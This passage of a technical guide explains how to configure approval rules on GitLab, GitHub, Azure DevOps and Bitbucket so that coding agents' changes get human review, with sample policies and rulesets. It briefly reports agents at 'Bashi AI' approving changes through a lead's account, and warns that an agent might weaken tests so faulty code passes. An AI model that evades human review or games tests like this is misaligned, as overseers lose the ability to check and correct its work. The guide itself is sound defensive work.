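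Other Duo features have service accounts with more permissions than they may appear to need. GitLab's *DAP reviewer assignment* describes a feature that recommends reviewers for a pull request, and whose service account automatically gets the Developer role. That role is normally enough to approve under a project's general rule. The feature isn't designed to approve anything, and composite identity limits the account to what the person behind it may also do. An administrator who wants to be certain can still use a rule that names a group of people. The group needs to be larger than the required number, so that GitLab doesn't fall back on other Developers, which could include a service account.

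### Azure DevOps and Bitbucket

Microsoft's description of branch policies doesn't state whether a service principal or build identity can vote, but it suggests that they can. According to Microsoft, whoever can push to the pull request's branch can also vote unless an administrator restricts voting, and a coding agent needs permission to push. An administrator can check by having the service principal approve a pull request in a test repository that requires one vote.

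Copilot also reviews pull requests on Azure DevOps. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that the feature had left public preview and described the reviews as comments and suggested changes. The reviews probably don't add a vote, so a team that turns them on will likely need as many human approvals as before. A branch policy can automatically request a Copilot review for every pull request to a given branch.

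On Bitbucket Cloud, software usually signs in as an ordinary user, so its approval should count like anyone else's. It is less clear whether approvals made with a repository or workspace access token count, since these tokens don't belong to a user. The same is true of project and repository tokens on Bitbucket Data Center. Testing one token would settle the question, but the answer doesn't matter if the required approvals must come from default reviewers who are all people.

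### Should a machine's approval count?

Cornelißen's main objection is that a rule requiring one approval only counts approvals, although its purpose was to have a second person review the code. If Copilot supplies the approval, the company still meets the rule but may have broken a commitment to a second reviewer, which many companies have made in a certification, a customer contract or an internal policy. Whether Copilot is acceptable depends on the wording, since "a second developer" excludes it and "an approval" may not. Cornelißen advises asking the auditor before turning the feature on.

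GitHub's documentation also warns that Copilot can miss problems and make mistakes, and recommends adding a human review to Copilot's feedback. Cornelißen reads this as GitHub supplying the tool while leaving responsibility with the customer. *Copilot Code Reviews*, from a team at the UK's Ministry of Justice, describes automatic reviews that support the team's existing peer review and help find problems earlier.

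Machine reviewers could still prove better than people at finding bugs. Copilot's middle level of review now uses three models, and another to combine their findings, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). A reviewer that uses several models is less likely to have all the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code. On a long, tedious change, it may well find more bugs than Mina would when she is tired.

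But approval rules also protect against mistaken or malicious instructions, which better bug detection doesn't do. Suppose Dana asks for a feature that sends customers' addresses to an outside company. The code can be flawless, and Copilot may have no information showing that Dana's employer never agreed to this. Mina might know, or know whom to ask, and she can answer for her decision later. So a strict policy shouldn't count any machine's approval, however good machine review becomes. It can still require a machine review as a separate condition for merging.

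Cornelißen's division by file path is reasonable for less strict policies. Copilot could approve changes to documentation, tests and translations, while people approve anything that concerns logins, payments or dependencies. I would be wary only of letting Copilot approve changes to tests, because an agent that weakens a test can make faulty code appear to work.

A labeled machine approval is at least better than an unlabeled one. At Bashi AI, agents approved engineers' changes through the lead's account, so the record showed a person's approval. GitHub's API now labels Copilot's reviews, so an auditor can count human approvals separately. In GitLab Ultimate, a policy can require approvers to authenticate again, with a password or the company's single sign-on, before each approval. This should make it harder for an agent that has only a person's token to approve in that person's name.

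To guarantee human approval, a company can require it from a team that contains only people. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) introduced the "Required reviewers" rule, which makes this possible on GitHub. A company that sells a coding agent gives its customers the same advice. Charlie Labs' *Repo safety* recommends requiring one approval from a team of trusted humans, so that agents can propose and review code but a person has to approve it. The other platforms have close equivalents:

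| Platform | Requirement that only people can meet |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Required reviewers, 2 approvals from a team of people |
| GitLab Premium or Ultimate | Approval rule, 2 approvals from a group with only people as direct members |
| Azure DevOps | Required reviewer policy with one group of people, 2 approvals |
| Bitbucket Cloud Premium | 2 approvals from default reviewers, with only people on the list |
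| Bitbucket Data Center | 2 approvals from default reviewers, drawn from a group of people |

The required number of approvals has to be set in the team's rule. If the general rule requires two approvals and the team's rule only one, a bot can supply the second. Where the platform counts Dana's approval of her own agent's work, the team's rule should require three.

### GitLab's exemptions

Some automated jobs can't wait for a reviewer, or were built to push directly to a protected branch. They copy repositories between servers, write release notes or raise version numbers. *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* (sashi_kumar, 2025), a GitLab design document, explains that approval policies blocked such jobs, and that customers responded by writing risky scripts of their own or removing the policy from the project.

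GitLab 18.2 introduced a way to exempt service accounts and access tokens from merge request approval policies, which are an Ultimate-tier feature (*Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*). An administrator lists the ID of the account or token in a policy, and GitLab stops enforcing that policy for it. GitLab records each use of an exemption as an audit event in the project that stores the company's security policies. According to the design document, the event for a push identifies the account or token and the branch.

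People who use an exemption have to give a reason, but GitLab describes no such step for service accounts. The log may therefore show that a service account pushed to "main" on Tuesday night but not why it did. The log is of little use unless somebody compares the events with the jobs the company expected to run.

GitLab's *Security policy bypass_settings ignored for service accounts when evaluating approval rules* reports a fault in these exemptions. A customer running GitLab 18.3.2 on its own servers had exempted the service account for Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates. The account could push directly to a protected branch, as intended, but when it opened a pull request, GitLab still required approval and recorded no exemption in the audit log.

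The design document may explain the difference, because its diagram of exemptions for service accounts covers only pushes. But the fault report describes logging exempted pull requests under a separate event as the expected behaviour, which suggests that GitLab meant the exemption to cover them too. It is unclear whether GitLab has since fixed the fault, so a company that relies on the exemption should test it on the version it runs.

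The fault doesn't harm security, since its only effect is to require an approval that the company had waived. The obvious workaround, letting Renovate push directly to the protected branch, is worse because it leaves no pull request for anyone to read, even afterward. Until the exemption works, having a person approve the updates is safer.

GitLab also lets a policy exempt everyone with a given role. Since GitLab gives some Duo service accounts the Developer role automatically, an exemption for Developers might include them. Exempting individual accounts or tokens instead avoids this.

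### Exemptions on the other platforms

On GitHub, an administrator who adds an app to a ruleset's bypass list can limit the exemption to pull requests. The app must then still open a pull request, which leaves a visible record of what it merged. This is the better choice for any app that doesn't need to push directly to the protected branch.

GitHub recently changed the rule that automatically requests Copilot reviews so that it skips accounts on the bypass list. A company might add its agent's app to the list just to save the cost of reviewing every draft. But the list applies to the whole ruleset, so if that ruleset also requires approvals, the app can bypass those too. Putting the Copilot rule in its own ruleset separates the two exemptions. Charlie Labs advises customers to give agents neither bypass nor administrator permissions.

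Azure DevOps has two permissions for bypassing branch policies. "Bypass policies when completing pull requests" lets an account merge a pull request that hasn't met the policies. "Bypass policies when pushing" lets it push commits to the protected branch without a pull request. An agent's account should have neither, and an administrator should check the groups it belongs to as well as the account itself. Build identities need particular care because several pipelines can share one. An exemption for the pipeline that raises version numbers would also cover a pipeline that runs a coding agent under the same identity.

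Bitbucket handles exemptions through branch permissions. On Bitbucket Cloud, write access to a protected branch is effectively an exemption, as Boudale's warning about default reviewers implies. An agent's bot user needs write access only to the branches it works on. Bitbucket Data Center can block changes made to a branch without a pull request, and administrators can exempt users, groups and access keys from this rule. The agent's user and keys should not be exempt.

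### Dependency updates and coding agents

Dependency updates are the most common reason to exempt a bot from approval rules, and the exemption can be reasonable if the bot does nothing else. But a company might connect a new coding agent to the existing `updates-bot` account because that account already has access to every repository. The exemption covers every change the account makes, whether it raises a version number or rewrites the login page, so a developer could have the agent merge whatever they asked for without anyone's approval.

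Giving each job its own account and exempting only the updates account prevents this. The company also has to store the updates account's token where the agent can't read it, because a platform grants the exemption to any software that presents the token. If both jobs run in the same pipeline, separate accounts offer little protection.

On GitLab Ultimate, an exemption can apply to a single token, which is narrower than exempting an account that may have several:

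```yaml
bypass_settings:
  access_tokens:
    - id: 123
```

Separate accounts are still better there because they make the audit log easier to read and bring the updates bot closer to SLSA's standard for a trusted robot.

Even a bot that only updates dependencies brings outsiders' code into the product. Cornelißen notes that attackers use dependency files to get malicious packages into other people's software, and that an attentive person might notice a package with a suspiciously familiar name. A company that can spare the time should have someone approve the updates. Renovate can combine many updates into one pull request, so the reviewer might give one approval a week instead of thirty.

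## Defaults, paid plans and who can change the settings

Exemptions only matter where approval is required, and none of the four platforms requires it by default in a new repository. GitLab comes closest, since a new project's main branch starts out "Fully protected", which stops Developers but not Maintainers from pushing to it, according to GitLab's *Default branch*. On GitHub, Azure DevOps and Bitbucket, an administrator has to add the first rule, unless the organization already has one that covers every repository.

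| Product | New repository | After an administrator requires approvals |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab Free | Developers can't push to the main branch, and approvals are optional | Not available |
| GitLab Premium or Ultimate | The same | Pull requests need approval, but Maintainers can still push directly |
| GitHub | No rules | Every change needs an approved pull request |
| Azure DevOps | No policies | Every change needs an approved pull request, and one vote to reject blocks it |
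| Bitbucket Cloud | No merge checks | Premium can block the merge, and other plans only warn |
| Bitbucket Data Center | No required approvals | Bitbucket blocks the merge |

Requiring approvals also brings some other rules into force. In the next table, "fixed" means that no setting can turn the rule off.

| Rule | GitLab Premium or Ultimate | GitHub | Azure DevOps | Bitbucket Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
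| The author's approval doesn't count | On by default | Fixed | On by default | Fixed |
| The requester's approval of an agent's work doesn't count | On by default, with composite identity | Fixed for Copilot | No such rule | No such rule |
| Committers or the latest pusher can't approve | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default | No such rule |
| New changes void approvals | On by default | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default, Premium only |
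| Nobody can push directly to the branch | Off by default for Maintainers | Comes with required approvals | Comes with required approvals | Separate setting |

The default for stale approvals is the one most likely to surprise an administrator. If the administrator of a GitHub repository requires one approval and changes nothing else, Mina can approve the agent's code, Lee can push a fix, and the pull request can still merge on Mina's earlier approval. The same can happen on Azure DevOps and Bitbucket Cloud, but on GitLab, Mina would have to approve again. The two rules that GitHub preselects in a new ruleset only stop people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history.

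### What each plan includes

| Product | Without a paid plan | What a paid plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Optional approvals | Premium adds required approvals, and Ultimate adds approval policies |
| GitHub | Rulesets in public repositories | Pro, Team and Enterprise Cloud add rulesets in private repositories |
| Azure DevOps | Branch policies | Microsoft lists no paid plan for them |
| Bitbucket Cloud | Warnings about unmet checks | Premium can block the merge |

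On GitLab's Free tier, anyone with at least the Developer role can approve a merge request, but approvals are not required to merge, according to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*.

Microsoft requires only the right permission to set branch policies on Azure DevOps, so the policies appear to be included with the product, though a company may still have to pay for its users' access. If so, a small company with private code and no paid plan could enforce approvals on Azure DevOps, but not on GitLab, GitHub or Bitbucket Cloud.

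Teams that can't upgrade can still limit who merges. For branches that go to production, GitLab's *Protected branches* recommends letting only Maintainers merge and setting "Allowed to push and merge" to "No one". Both settings work on the Free tier. If Dana is a Developer, only a Maintainer can then merge her agent's change. This is weaker than required approval because a Maintainer can still merge their own work. Bitbucket Cloud also lets administrators choose who can merge into a branch, according to Atlassian's *Pull request and merge settings*.

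Bitbucket Premium blocks merges only after an administrator selects "Prevent a merge with unresolved merge checks" for the branch, according to Atlassian's Boudale in *Inquiry about Preventing Self-Merge for Authors* (shivam, 2025), a thread on the company's forum. Boudale added that Bitbucket had no way to stop authors from merging their own pull requests. That does little harm if enough other people have to approve first.

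GitLab Premium includes the rules on authors, committers and stale approvals. The main reason to pay for Ultimate is to keep a project's Maintainers from loosening those rules. How much a company needs that depends on where it runs GitLab.

### Locking GitLab's approval rules

By default, the author of a GitLab pull request can edit its approval rules if they have at least the Developer role, and so can the project's Maintainers and Owners. Under composite identity, Dana is the author of her agent's pull request. She can't approve it, but she could lower the number of approvals it needs. The setting "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests" closes this gap. What else it locks depends on the level at which an administrator turns it on:

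| Level | Can authors edit the rules on their own pull request? | Can Maintainers turn the setting off? | Can Maintainers edit the project's list of rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top-level group | No | No | Yes |
| Instance | No | No | No |

An instance is a complete GitLab installation, so the last row applies only to Self-Managed and Dedicated. The setting there is called "Prevent editing approval rules in projects and merge requests", and it also locks each project's list of rules, according to GitLab's *Merge request approvals* documentation for instance administrators.

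GitLab.com customers can't change instance settings. On Premium, they can stop Dana from editing the rules on her own pull request, but a Maintainer can still go into the project's settings and reduce the security team's rule from two approvals to one. An approval policy prevents this but requires Ultimate.

The author and committer rules are easier to lock, because when they are turned on for a top-level group, GitLab applies them to all its projects and Maintainers can't turn them off. If a rule is left off for the group, each project can have its own setting. The committer rule is off by default, so a company should turn it on for the group.

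People who can push directly to the protected branch don't need a pull request, so approval rules don't affect them. In GitLab, setting "Allowed to push and merge" to "No one" blocks direct pushes. An administrator should select that value explicitly, because GitLab warns that leaving the field empty doesn't restrict pushes.

In GitLab, a top-level group can protect a branch in all its projects, but a project's Maintainer can add a second rule for the same branch. For most settings, GitLab applies the more permissive of the two rules. On Premium and Ultimate, a company can prevent this by using the API to limit who may unprotect the branch, because anyone without that right also can't create or change its protection.

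A GitLab rule can also stop working without anyone editing it. If nobody can satisfy a rule, GitLab approves it automatically so that the pull request isn't stuck. For example, if the only member of the security group starts an agent, she counts as the author of its pull request and can't approve it, so the security rule no longer blocks the merge.

GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about rules that require more approvals than they have eligible approvers. One page lists them among the rules that GitLab approves automatically, but according to another, GitLab counts other Developers' approvals towards them. A group with more eligible approvers than the rule requires prevents both outcomes. With an Ultimate approval policy, GitLab blocks the merge if nobody can satisfy the rule.

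### Approval policies and warn mode

An approval policy is a file in a separate GitLab project, which a company can put under the security team's control. The policy's settings override those of the projects it covers. The policy editor saves each change as a pull request in the policy project, but GitLab also accepts direct commits to that project's main branch. The policy project therefore needs to require approvals and block direct pushes.

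A policy can override seven settings. Three of them apply for as long as the policy is active. Two of these stop people from removing a branch's protection, which matters because GitLab enforces approval policies only on protected branches, and the third blocks direct pushes. The other four apply only to pull requests that violate the policy:

- The author can't approve.
- Committers can't approve.
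- New commits remove earlier approvals.
- Approvers have to authenticate again.

GitLab lists these four settings for policies that use the rule type `any_merge_request`, which can cover either every pull request or only those with unsigned commits. If a company chooses unsigned commits and Dana's agent signs its work, the pull request doesn't violate the policy, so the project's own settings determine whether Lee can approve after pushing a signed fix. Choosing `commits: any` should bring every pull request under the policy. Also turning on the author and committer rules for the top-level group protects the company if it has misjudged what counts as a violation.

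GitLab policies are in `enforce` mode unless an administrator chooses `warn`, which lets a company try out a policy before enforcing it. In warn mode, GitLab comments on each pull request that violates the policy, and a developer can proceed without the required approval by giving a reason. GitLab also stops enforcing the policy's approval settings, so if a project's own settings are looser, those apply until the trial ends. A company should keep the strict settings on in its projects during the trial and give someone a date to end it.

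An administrator should also leave `fallback_behavior` at its default, `closed`, so that GitLab requires approval when it can't evaluate a rule. If the setting is `open`, GitLab doesn't require approval for that rule.

### Who can change GitHub's rules

Anyone with admin access to a GitHub repository, or a custom role that includes the "edit repository rules" permission, can edit or delete its rulesets. A strict policy therefore belongs in an organization-wide ruleset, which a repository administrator shouldn't be able to change. It's worth checking that the company's plan includes organization-wide rulesets and having a repository administrator try to change one.

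People can also override a reviewer without changing the ruleset. If Mina requests changes, GitHub normally blocks the merge until she approves. But anyone with write permission can dismiss her review, a feature meant for when the reviewer is away. Dana could therefore dismiss Mina's objection to code from Dana's own agent, and the pull request could then merge once other people approved it.

In July 2026, GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* announced a setting that closes this gap. An administrator lists the people, teams and apps that can dismiss reviews. For agents' changes, a short list of people who rarely request work from agents would work well, and it should not include the agent's app. GitHub announced the setting for repository-level rulesets, so the repository's administrators can probably edit the list. A company that relies on it also has to be careful about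 who gets admin access.

### Who can change the rules on Azure DevOps and Bitbucket

On Azure DevOps, members of the Project Administrators group and anyone with the "Edit policies" permission for the repository can change branch policies, so they could temporarily turn off the reviewer policy. A developer who can edit policies but not bypass them is therefore hardly restricted, and an administrator should review both permissions together.

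A single policy can cover one branch or all matching branches in a project's repositories, according to Microsoft's *Optimizing Git policy management at scale* (2026). Defining it for the whole project saves work and should prevent people who can edit policies in only one repository from changing it. But each policy belongs to one project, so a company with forty projects needs at least forty copies, and each project's administrators can change theirs. The closest substitute for locking the policy is limiting the Project Administrators group to a few people who don't write the project's code.

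A policy can also appear in the settings without stopping a merge. In Microsoft's sample list of policies, one required-reviewers policy is set to blocking but disabled, and another is enabled but not blocking. Anyone checking the settings therefore has to look at both fields.

On Bitbucket Cloud, repository administrators control merge checks, default reviewers and who can push to a branch. Workspace administrators, who manage the company's whole account, install and configure custom merge checks, but repository administrators decide whether to enable them. A company can keep developers from changing the rules by giving them only write access and reserving repository administration for people outside the team, which is easy with a platform team but awkward in a startup of five.

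Bitbucket Data Center handles this better, since project administrators can stop repository administrators from changing a merge check. Project administrators can still change it themselves, so they need to be people the company trusts with the policy.

### Exemptions for people

Every platform lets an organization exempt people from approval rules for emergencies. GitHub's bypass list can include roles and teams. Bypass permissions on Azure DevOps and write access to a protected branch on Bitbucket Cloud work the same way for people and service accounts. GitLab Ultimate's approval policies can exempt named people, groups or roles, who must give a reason when they bypass the rules to merge a pull request or push to the branch.

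For most companies, exempting a small emergency team from the approval rule and reviewing every use the next morning is safer than exempting nobody. If nobody is exempt and the website fails at night while no second reviewer is awake, the engineer on call will probably ask an administrator to switch the rule off. That exposes every open pull request in the repository until somebody remembers to switch it back on, whereas an exemption affects only the changes for which somebody uses it. Exempting a role such as Maintainer is too broad, because everyone who later gets the role also gets the exemption.

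If an agent works through an exempt person's account, the platform applies that person's exemption to the agent's changes too. This could have happened at Bashi AI if the lead's account had been exempt. Giving the agent its own account, with no exemption, prevents this. Where developers run agents on their laptops with their own tokens, the emergency team should use separate accounts that they sign in to only for emergencies.

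### Noticing when a setting changes

Someone always has permission to change the rules, so a company also needs a way to find out when they do. It can read a log of changes or regularly compare the current settings with the intended ones.

GitLab records an event when somebody changes the rules on authors, committers or stale approvals, or edits an approval rule. It also records an event for invalid rules, which should help a company find pull requests that merged because nobody could satisfy a rule. According to GitLab's *Audit event types*, Premium customers can look these events up, and Ultimate customers can also have GitLab send them to another system as they happen. GitLab doesn't save an event when somebody approves a pull request, so a company that wants approvals in its log needs Ultimate to send them there. Ultimate also records changes to security policies, within five minutes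 according to GitLab's *Security policy audit events*.

A log shows what changed but not whether the current settings are right, and someone has to read it. GitLab's *Compliance features for users* calls periodic manual checks error-prone and time-consuming, and recommends automation. On Ultimate, a company can define the settings it expects in a compliance framework, a list of requirements that it attaches to projects. GitLab's *Compliance frameworks* lists ready-made checks that match much of a strict policy:

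- Pull requests need at least two approvals.
- Authors and committers can't approve.
- People can't edit the approval rules.
- New commits reset approvals.
- Nobody can push directly to the main branch.

GitLab's *Compliance standards* lists the first three items as its checks for the separation-of-duties requirement in the CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix, a cloud security standard. The ready-made checks cover approval by a particular team only through code owners, so a company would have to check its security team's rule another way. Making the framework the group's default applies it to new and imported projects, but administrators have to add it to existing projects themselves.

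GitLab checks each project against its framework every 12 hours, and whenever somebody attaches or edits the framework. The *Compliance status report* shows any failures. If a Maintainer switches off a rule and restores it a few hours later, the scans could miss the lapse. The audit log would still show both changes, so a company that wants to catch short lapses needs the log as well as the scans.

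Microsoft also corrects incorrect settings. For each of its repositories, an internal service compares the policies that should apply with those that do, then creates, updates or deletes policies until the two match. Azat Galiev, the engineer who described the service, gave the example of requiring approval from one or two human reviewers on every production branch. Large departments set their own targets, and organizations, projects and repositories can have exceptions.

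The main difficulty was that Azure DevOps could list every policy protecting a given branch, including inherited ones, but not every policy for a repository and all its branches at once. Microsoft's service therefore downloaded every policy in a project and filtered the results, which meant hundreds of megabytes per request in the largest projects. An older query also returns only the policies defined for the exact branch named. A script that uses it to check `releases/v1` would miss a policy on `releases/*` and could report a protected branch as unprotected.

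In 2026, Microsoft added an option that returns every policy affecting a repository and its branches, including inherited ones. This cut the service's total running time from 1,000–3,000 hours a day to 100–150. Azure DevOps Services customers can also use the option, and Microsoft planned to include it in the next major update of Azure DevOps Server.

Most companies don't need anything on that scale. A nightly script that reports differences would be enough, and it can work on all four platforms. On GitHub, anyone with read access to a repository can view its rulesets, so the script doesn't need permission to change them. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings API* returns a group's settings on both Premium and Ultimate, but it requires the Owner role in the group. The company should therefore store the script's GitLab token where no coding agent can read it. A service that corrects settings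 needs even more care because its account can change the approval rules in every repository it manages.

Restoring a setting doesn't undo what merged while it was off. When the company finds a lapse, it should use the log to establish when the lapse began and ended, list the pull requests merged in between, and have somebody independent review any that lacked the required approvals.

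## One policy configured and tested on all four platforms

All four platforms can enforce most of the seven requirements, but only GitLab has settings that stop both Dana and Lee from approving. On the other three, a company has to add its own check or require more approvals.

The configurations below protect a branch named `main` on GitLab Ultimate, GitHub Team or Enterprise Cloud, Azure DevOps Services and Bitbucket Cloud Premium. The agent is Copilot on GitHub. It uses composite identity on GitLab and has its own account on Azure DevOps and Bitbucket.

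On each platform, the administrator first creates two groups. `reviewers` contains everyone who may approve, and `security` contains the security engineers, who are also in `reviewers`. Neither group contains a service account.

### A check for independent approvals

The gaps on GitHub, Azure DevOps and Bitbucket are similar enough that one small program can close them. For each pull request, it would:

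1. List the requester, the pull request's author, and everyone named as an author or committer of its commits.
2. Take the current approvals and discard any from those people or from accounts outside `reviewers`.
3. Pass if at least two approvals remain, one of them from `security`.

The program can find out who asked Copilot for the work from the co-author line of Copilot's commits. For other agents, the tool that starts the agent has to record the requester somewhere that neither the requester nor the agent can edit. The names in Git commits can be wrong, so the program should also record which account made each push, if the platform provides this information.

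On GitHub, the program runs as an app and reports its result as a required status check. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules*, GitHub checks the commit for that result, but people approve after the commit exists, so the app has to run again whenever somebody approves or GitHub dismisses an approval. On Azure DevOps, the program posts a status to the pull request, and on Bitbucket Cloud it runs as a custom merge check. The program's code and its copy of the group lists need at least as much protection as `main`, because anyone who can edit them can decide whose approval counts.

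A company that doesn't want to maintain this program can require more approvals instead. If only one colleague has pushed a fix, requiring three approvals on GitHub, or four on Azure DevOps or Bitbucket, guarantees that at least two come from people who had no part in the change.

### GitLab Ultimate

1. In the top-level group's settings, turn on "Prevent approval by merge request creator", "Prevent approvals by users who add commits" and "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests".
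2. Protect `main` and set "Allowed to push and merge" to "No one".
3. Create a custom role that includes permission to approve, such as GitLab's example "AppSec Engineer", and give it to the members of `security`.
4. Link a security policy project to the top-level group. GitLab lets project Owners select the policy project for their own project, so a link made there would be easier for them to change.
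5. Add the policy below to `.gitlab/security-policies/policy.yml` in the policy project, through a pull request.

```yaml
approval_policy:
  - name: Two people for main
    enabled: true
    enforcement_type: enforce
    rules:
      - type: any_merge_request
        branches: [main]
        commits: any
    actions:
      - type: require_approval
        approvals_required: 2
        group_approvers: [example-company/reviewers]
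      - type: require_approval
        approvals_required: 1
        role_approvers: [1002816]  # AppSec Engineer
    approval_settings:
      prevent_approval_by_author: true
      prevent_approval_by_commit_author: true
      remove_approvals_with_new_commit: true
      block_branch_modification: true
      prevent_pushing_and_force_pushing: true
    fallback_behavior:
      fail: closed
```

The number under `role_approvers` is the custom role's ID, which each company has to replace with its own. The first block names a group instead of the Developer role because agents' service accounts also have that role. The policy has no `bypass_settings`, so it exempts nobody.

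The `prevent_approval_by_commit_author` setting is probably the committer rule under another name, because GitLab describes it as excluding people who contributed code and then refers to them as committers. However, its name suggests that it reads Git's author field. If it does, it would also stop Lee from approving after somebody else rebases the branch.

An administrator who wants to try the policy on one project can limit it with `policy_scope`. If the list of included projects is empty, GitLab treats it as missing and applies the policy to every project. To turn a policy off, the administrator has to set `enabled` to `false`. It also helps to wait before testing, because GitLab takes about a minute to update the rules after somebody protects a branch, and up to ten minutes if somebody commits a policy change directly instead of merging it.

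### GitHub

1. Leave Copilot approvals off for the whole enterprise, or for the organization if there is no enterprise account.
2. In the organization's Actions settings, clear "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests".
3. Give the `reviewers` and `security` teams write permission, and install the app that checks for independent approvals.
4. Create the ruleset below in a test repository with `POST /repos/OWNER/REPO/rulesets`.
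5. In the web form, restrict who can dismiss reviews to a few people who rarely request work from agents.
6. After testing, recreate the ruleset for the whole organization and choose the repositories it covers.

```json
{
  "name": "Two people for main",
  "target": "branch",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "bypass_actors": [],
  "conditions": {
    "ref_name": {"include": ["refs/heads/main"], "exclude": []}
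  },
  "rules": [
    {
      "type": "pull_request",
      "parameters": {
        "required_approving_review_count": 2,
        "dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push": true,
        "require_last_push_approval": true,
        "require_code_owner_review": false,
        "required_review_thread_resolution": false,
        "required_reviewers": [
          {
            "reviewer": {"id": 101, "type": "Team"},
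            "file_patterns": ["*", "**/*"],
            "minimum_approvals": 2
          },
          {
            "reviewer": {"id": 102, "type": "Team"},
            "file_patterns": ["*", "**/*"],
            "minimum_approvals": 1
          }
        ]
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "required_status_checks",
      "parameters": {
        "strict_required_status_checks_policy": false,
        "required_status_checks": [
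          {"context": "independent-approvals", "integration_id": 1234}
        ]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Team 101 is `reviewers` and team 102 is `security`. GitHub treats `integration_id` as optional, but the administrator should fill it in so that GitHub accepts the check only from the app. The web form may not list the app as a source at first, because GitHub lists an app only if it has the `statuses:write` permission, has recently submitted a check run and is already linked to a required check in the ruleset.

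Each team has two file patterns because GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about how GitHub interprets them. The page on rulesets says they follow `.gitignore` syntax, but the API reference says they use fnmatch, a similar syntax in which a single asterisk might not match files inside folders. Using both patterns should cover every file under either syntax. A pull request that changes one file at the top level and another inside a folder will test this.

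To confirm that the rules apply, the administrator can request `/repos/OWNER/REPO/rules/branches/main`. The response includes rules from the organization as well as the repository, and leaves out rulesets that are disabled or only being evaluated. If the pull request rule is missing, GitHub isn't enforcing it.

### Azure DevOps

The main reviewer policy has to go through the web portal or the REST API, because Microsoft's command-line options can't bar the latest pusher. Those commands also don't support Azure DevOps Server. For the API, the administrator sends this body to the project's `/_apis/policy/configurations?api-version=7.1` address as a `POST` request:

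```json
{
  "type": {"id": "fa4e907d-c16b-4a4c-9dfa-4906e5d171dd"},
  "isEnabled": true,
  "isBlocking": true,
  "settings": {
    "minimumApproverCount": 2,
    "creatorVoteCounts": false,
    "blockLastPusherVote": true,
    "requireVoteOnEachIteration": true,
    "requireVoteOnLastIteration": false,
    "resetOnSourcePush": true,
    "resetRejectionsOnSourcePush": false,
    "allowDownvotes": false,
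    "scope": [
      {
        "repositoryId": "REPOSITORY-ID",
        "refName": "refs/heads/main",
        "matchKind": "exact"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The long `id` selects the "Minimum number of reviewers" policy. Pasting it is safer than typing it, because the merge strategy policy's ID differs by only a few characters. The sample request in Microsoft's *Configurations* sets `isBlocking` to `false`, so an administrator who copies it unchanged gets a policy that doesn't block anything.

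Microsoft's sample also shows only two of the settings that control approval, the number of approvers and whether the author's vote counts. The names of the other settings come from a PowerShell Gallery script for creating these policies, *Set-AzDoBranchPolicyMinimalApproval.ps1*. The script is a poor source for the values, because it turns off the resets, the iteration rules and the ban on the latest pusher. It also counts the author's vote by default, even though the comment beside that option reads "Block self approval".

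A safer way to get the names is to set the policy once in the web portal, read it back through the API and reuse the result. This also shows whether Azure DevOps accepts `resetOnSourcePush` and `requireVoteOnEachIteration` together, which Microsoft doesn't explain. If it keeps only one, `resetOnSourcePush` is the better choice, because the check for independent approvals already covers Lee.

The remaining steps are easiest in the portal:

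1. Under "Automatically included reviewers", add `reviewers` as required with two approvals, and leave "Allow requestors to approve their own changes" clear.
2. Add a second policy of the same kind for `security`, with one approval.
3. Make sure that neither the agent's account nor any group it belongs to has either of the two bypass permissions.
4. Require the status that the check for independent approvals posts.

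To verify the result, the administrator can send a request to `/_apis/git/policy/configurations` with the repository's ID and `refName=~all`, a query that Microsoft added in 2026.

The API may also offer a way to stop a project's administrators from loosening the policy. Microsoft lists an `isEnterpriseManaged` field and states that changing or deleting a policy with this field set requires the "Manage Enterprise Policies" permission. If an ordinary company can set the field and withhold the permission from project administrators, it would have a safeguard that Azure DevOps otherwise lacks. Microsoft's one-line description doesn't explain who can grant the permission, so the company should count the requirement as unmet until it has tested this setup.

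### Bitbucket Cloud

A workspace administrator first installs the custom merge check. A repository administrator then makes the security engineers, and nobody else, default reviewers, and goes to Repository settings > Branch restrictions > Add a branch restriction. After entering `main` as the branch, the administrator chooses these settings, whose names come from Atlassian:

| Tab | Setting | Value |
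|---|---|---|
| Branch permissions | Write access | Only specific people or groups, with nobody listed |
| Branch permissions | Merge access via pull requests | `reviewers` |
| Merge settings | Minimum number of approvals | 2 |
| Merge settings | Minimum number of approvals from default reviewers | 1 |
| Merge settings | No changes are requested | On |
| Merge settings | Reset approvals when the source branch is modified | On |
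| Merge settings | Reset requested changes when the source branch is modified | Off |
| Merge settings | Prevent a merge with unresolved merge checks | On |

Only an emergency team, if the company has one, belongs under "Write access". Bitbucket automatically lets anyone with write access merge pull requests too.

On Bitbucket Cloud, two of the requirements conflict because a repository has only one list of default reviewers. The policy requires one approval from security, so the list should contain only security engineers. It also requires both approvals to come from people, so the list should contain everyone in `reviewers`. The settings above could let a bot give the second approval, but the custom merge check prevents this. Without that check, the company can require two approvals from default reviewers and list only security engineers, but then two security engineers would have to approve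 every change.

On Bitbucket Data Center, administrators can use the same numbers, add the Auto Unapprove plugin to reset approvals, and lock the merge checks for the whole project. They would need a plugin to exclude Dana and Lee.

### How far the settings go

This table covers only the settings, before the company adds its own check. "Partly met" means the platform enforces the requirement in some cases.

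| Requirement | GitLab | GitHub | Azure DevOps | Bitbucket Cloud | Compensating measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The requester's approval doesn't count | Met | Partly met, for Copilot | Not met | Not met | Check for independent approvals |
| 2. No committer's approval counts | Partly met, because a rebase can let Lee approve | Partly met, for the latest pusher | Partly met | Not met | Check for independent approvals |
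| 3. Two approvals, one from security | Met | Met | Met | Met | None needed |
| 4. New commits void approvals | Met | Met | Met | Met | None needed |
| 5. No service account's approval counts | Met, through `reviewers` | Met, through `reviewers` | Met, through `reviewers` | Partly met | Custom merge check |
| 6. The agent has no exemption | Met | Met | Met | Met | None needed |
| 7. Project administrators can't loosen the rules | Met | Met, with an organization ruleset | Not met | Not met | Administrators from outside the team, and a nightly comparison of settings |

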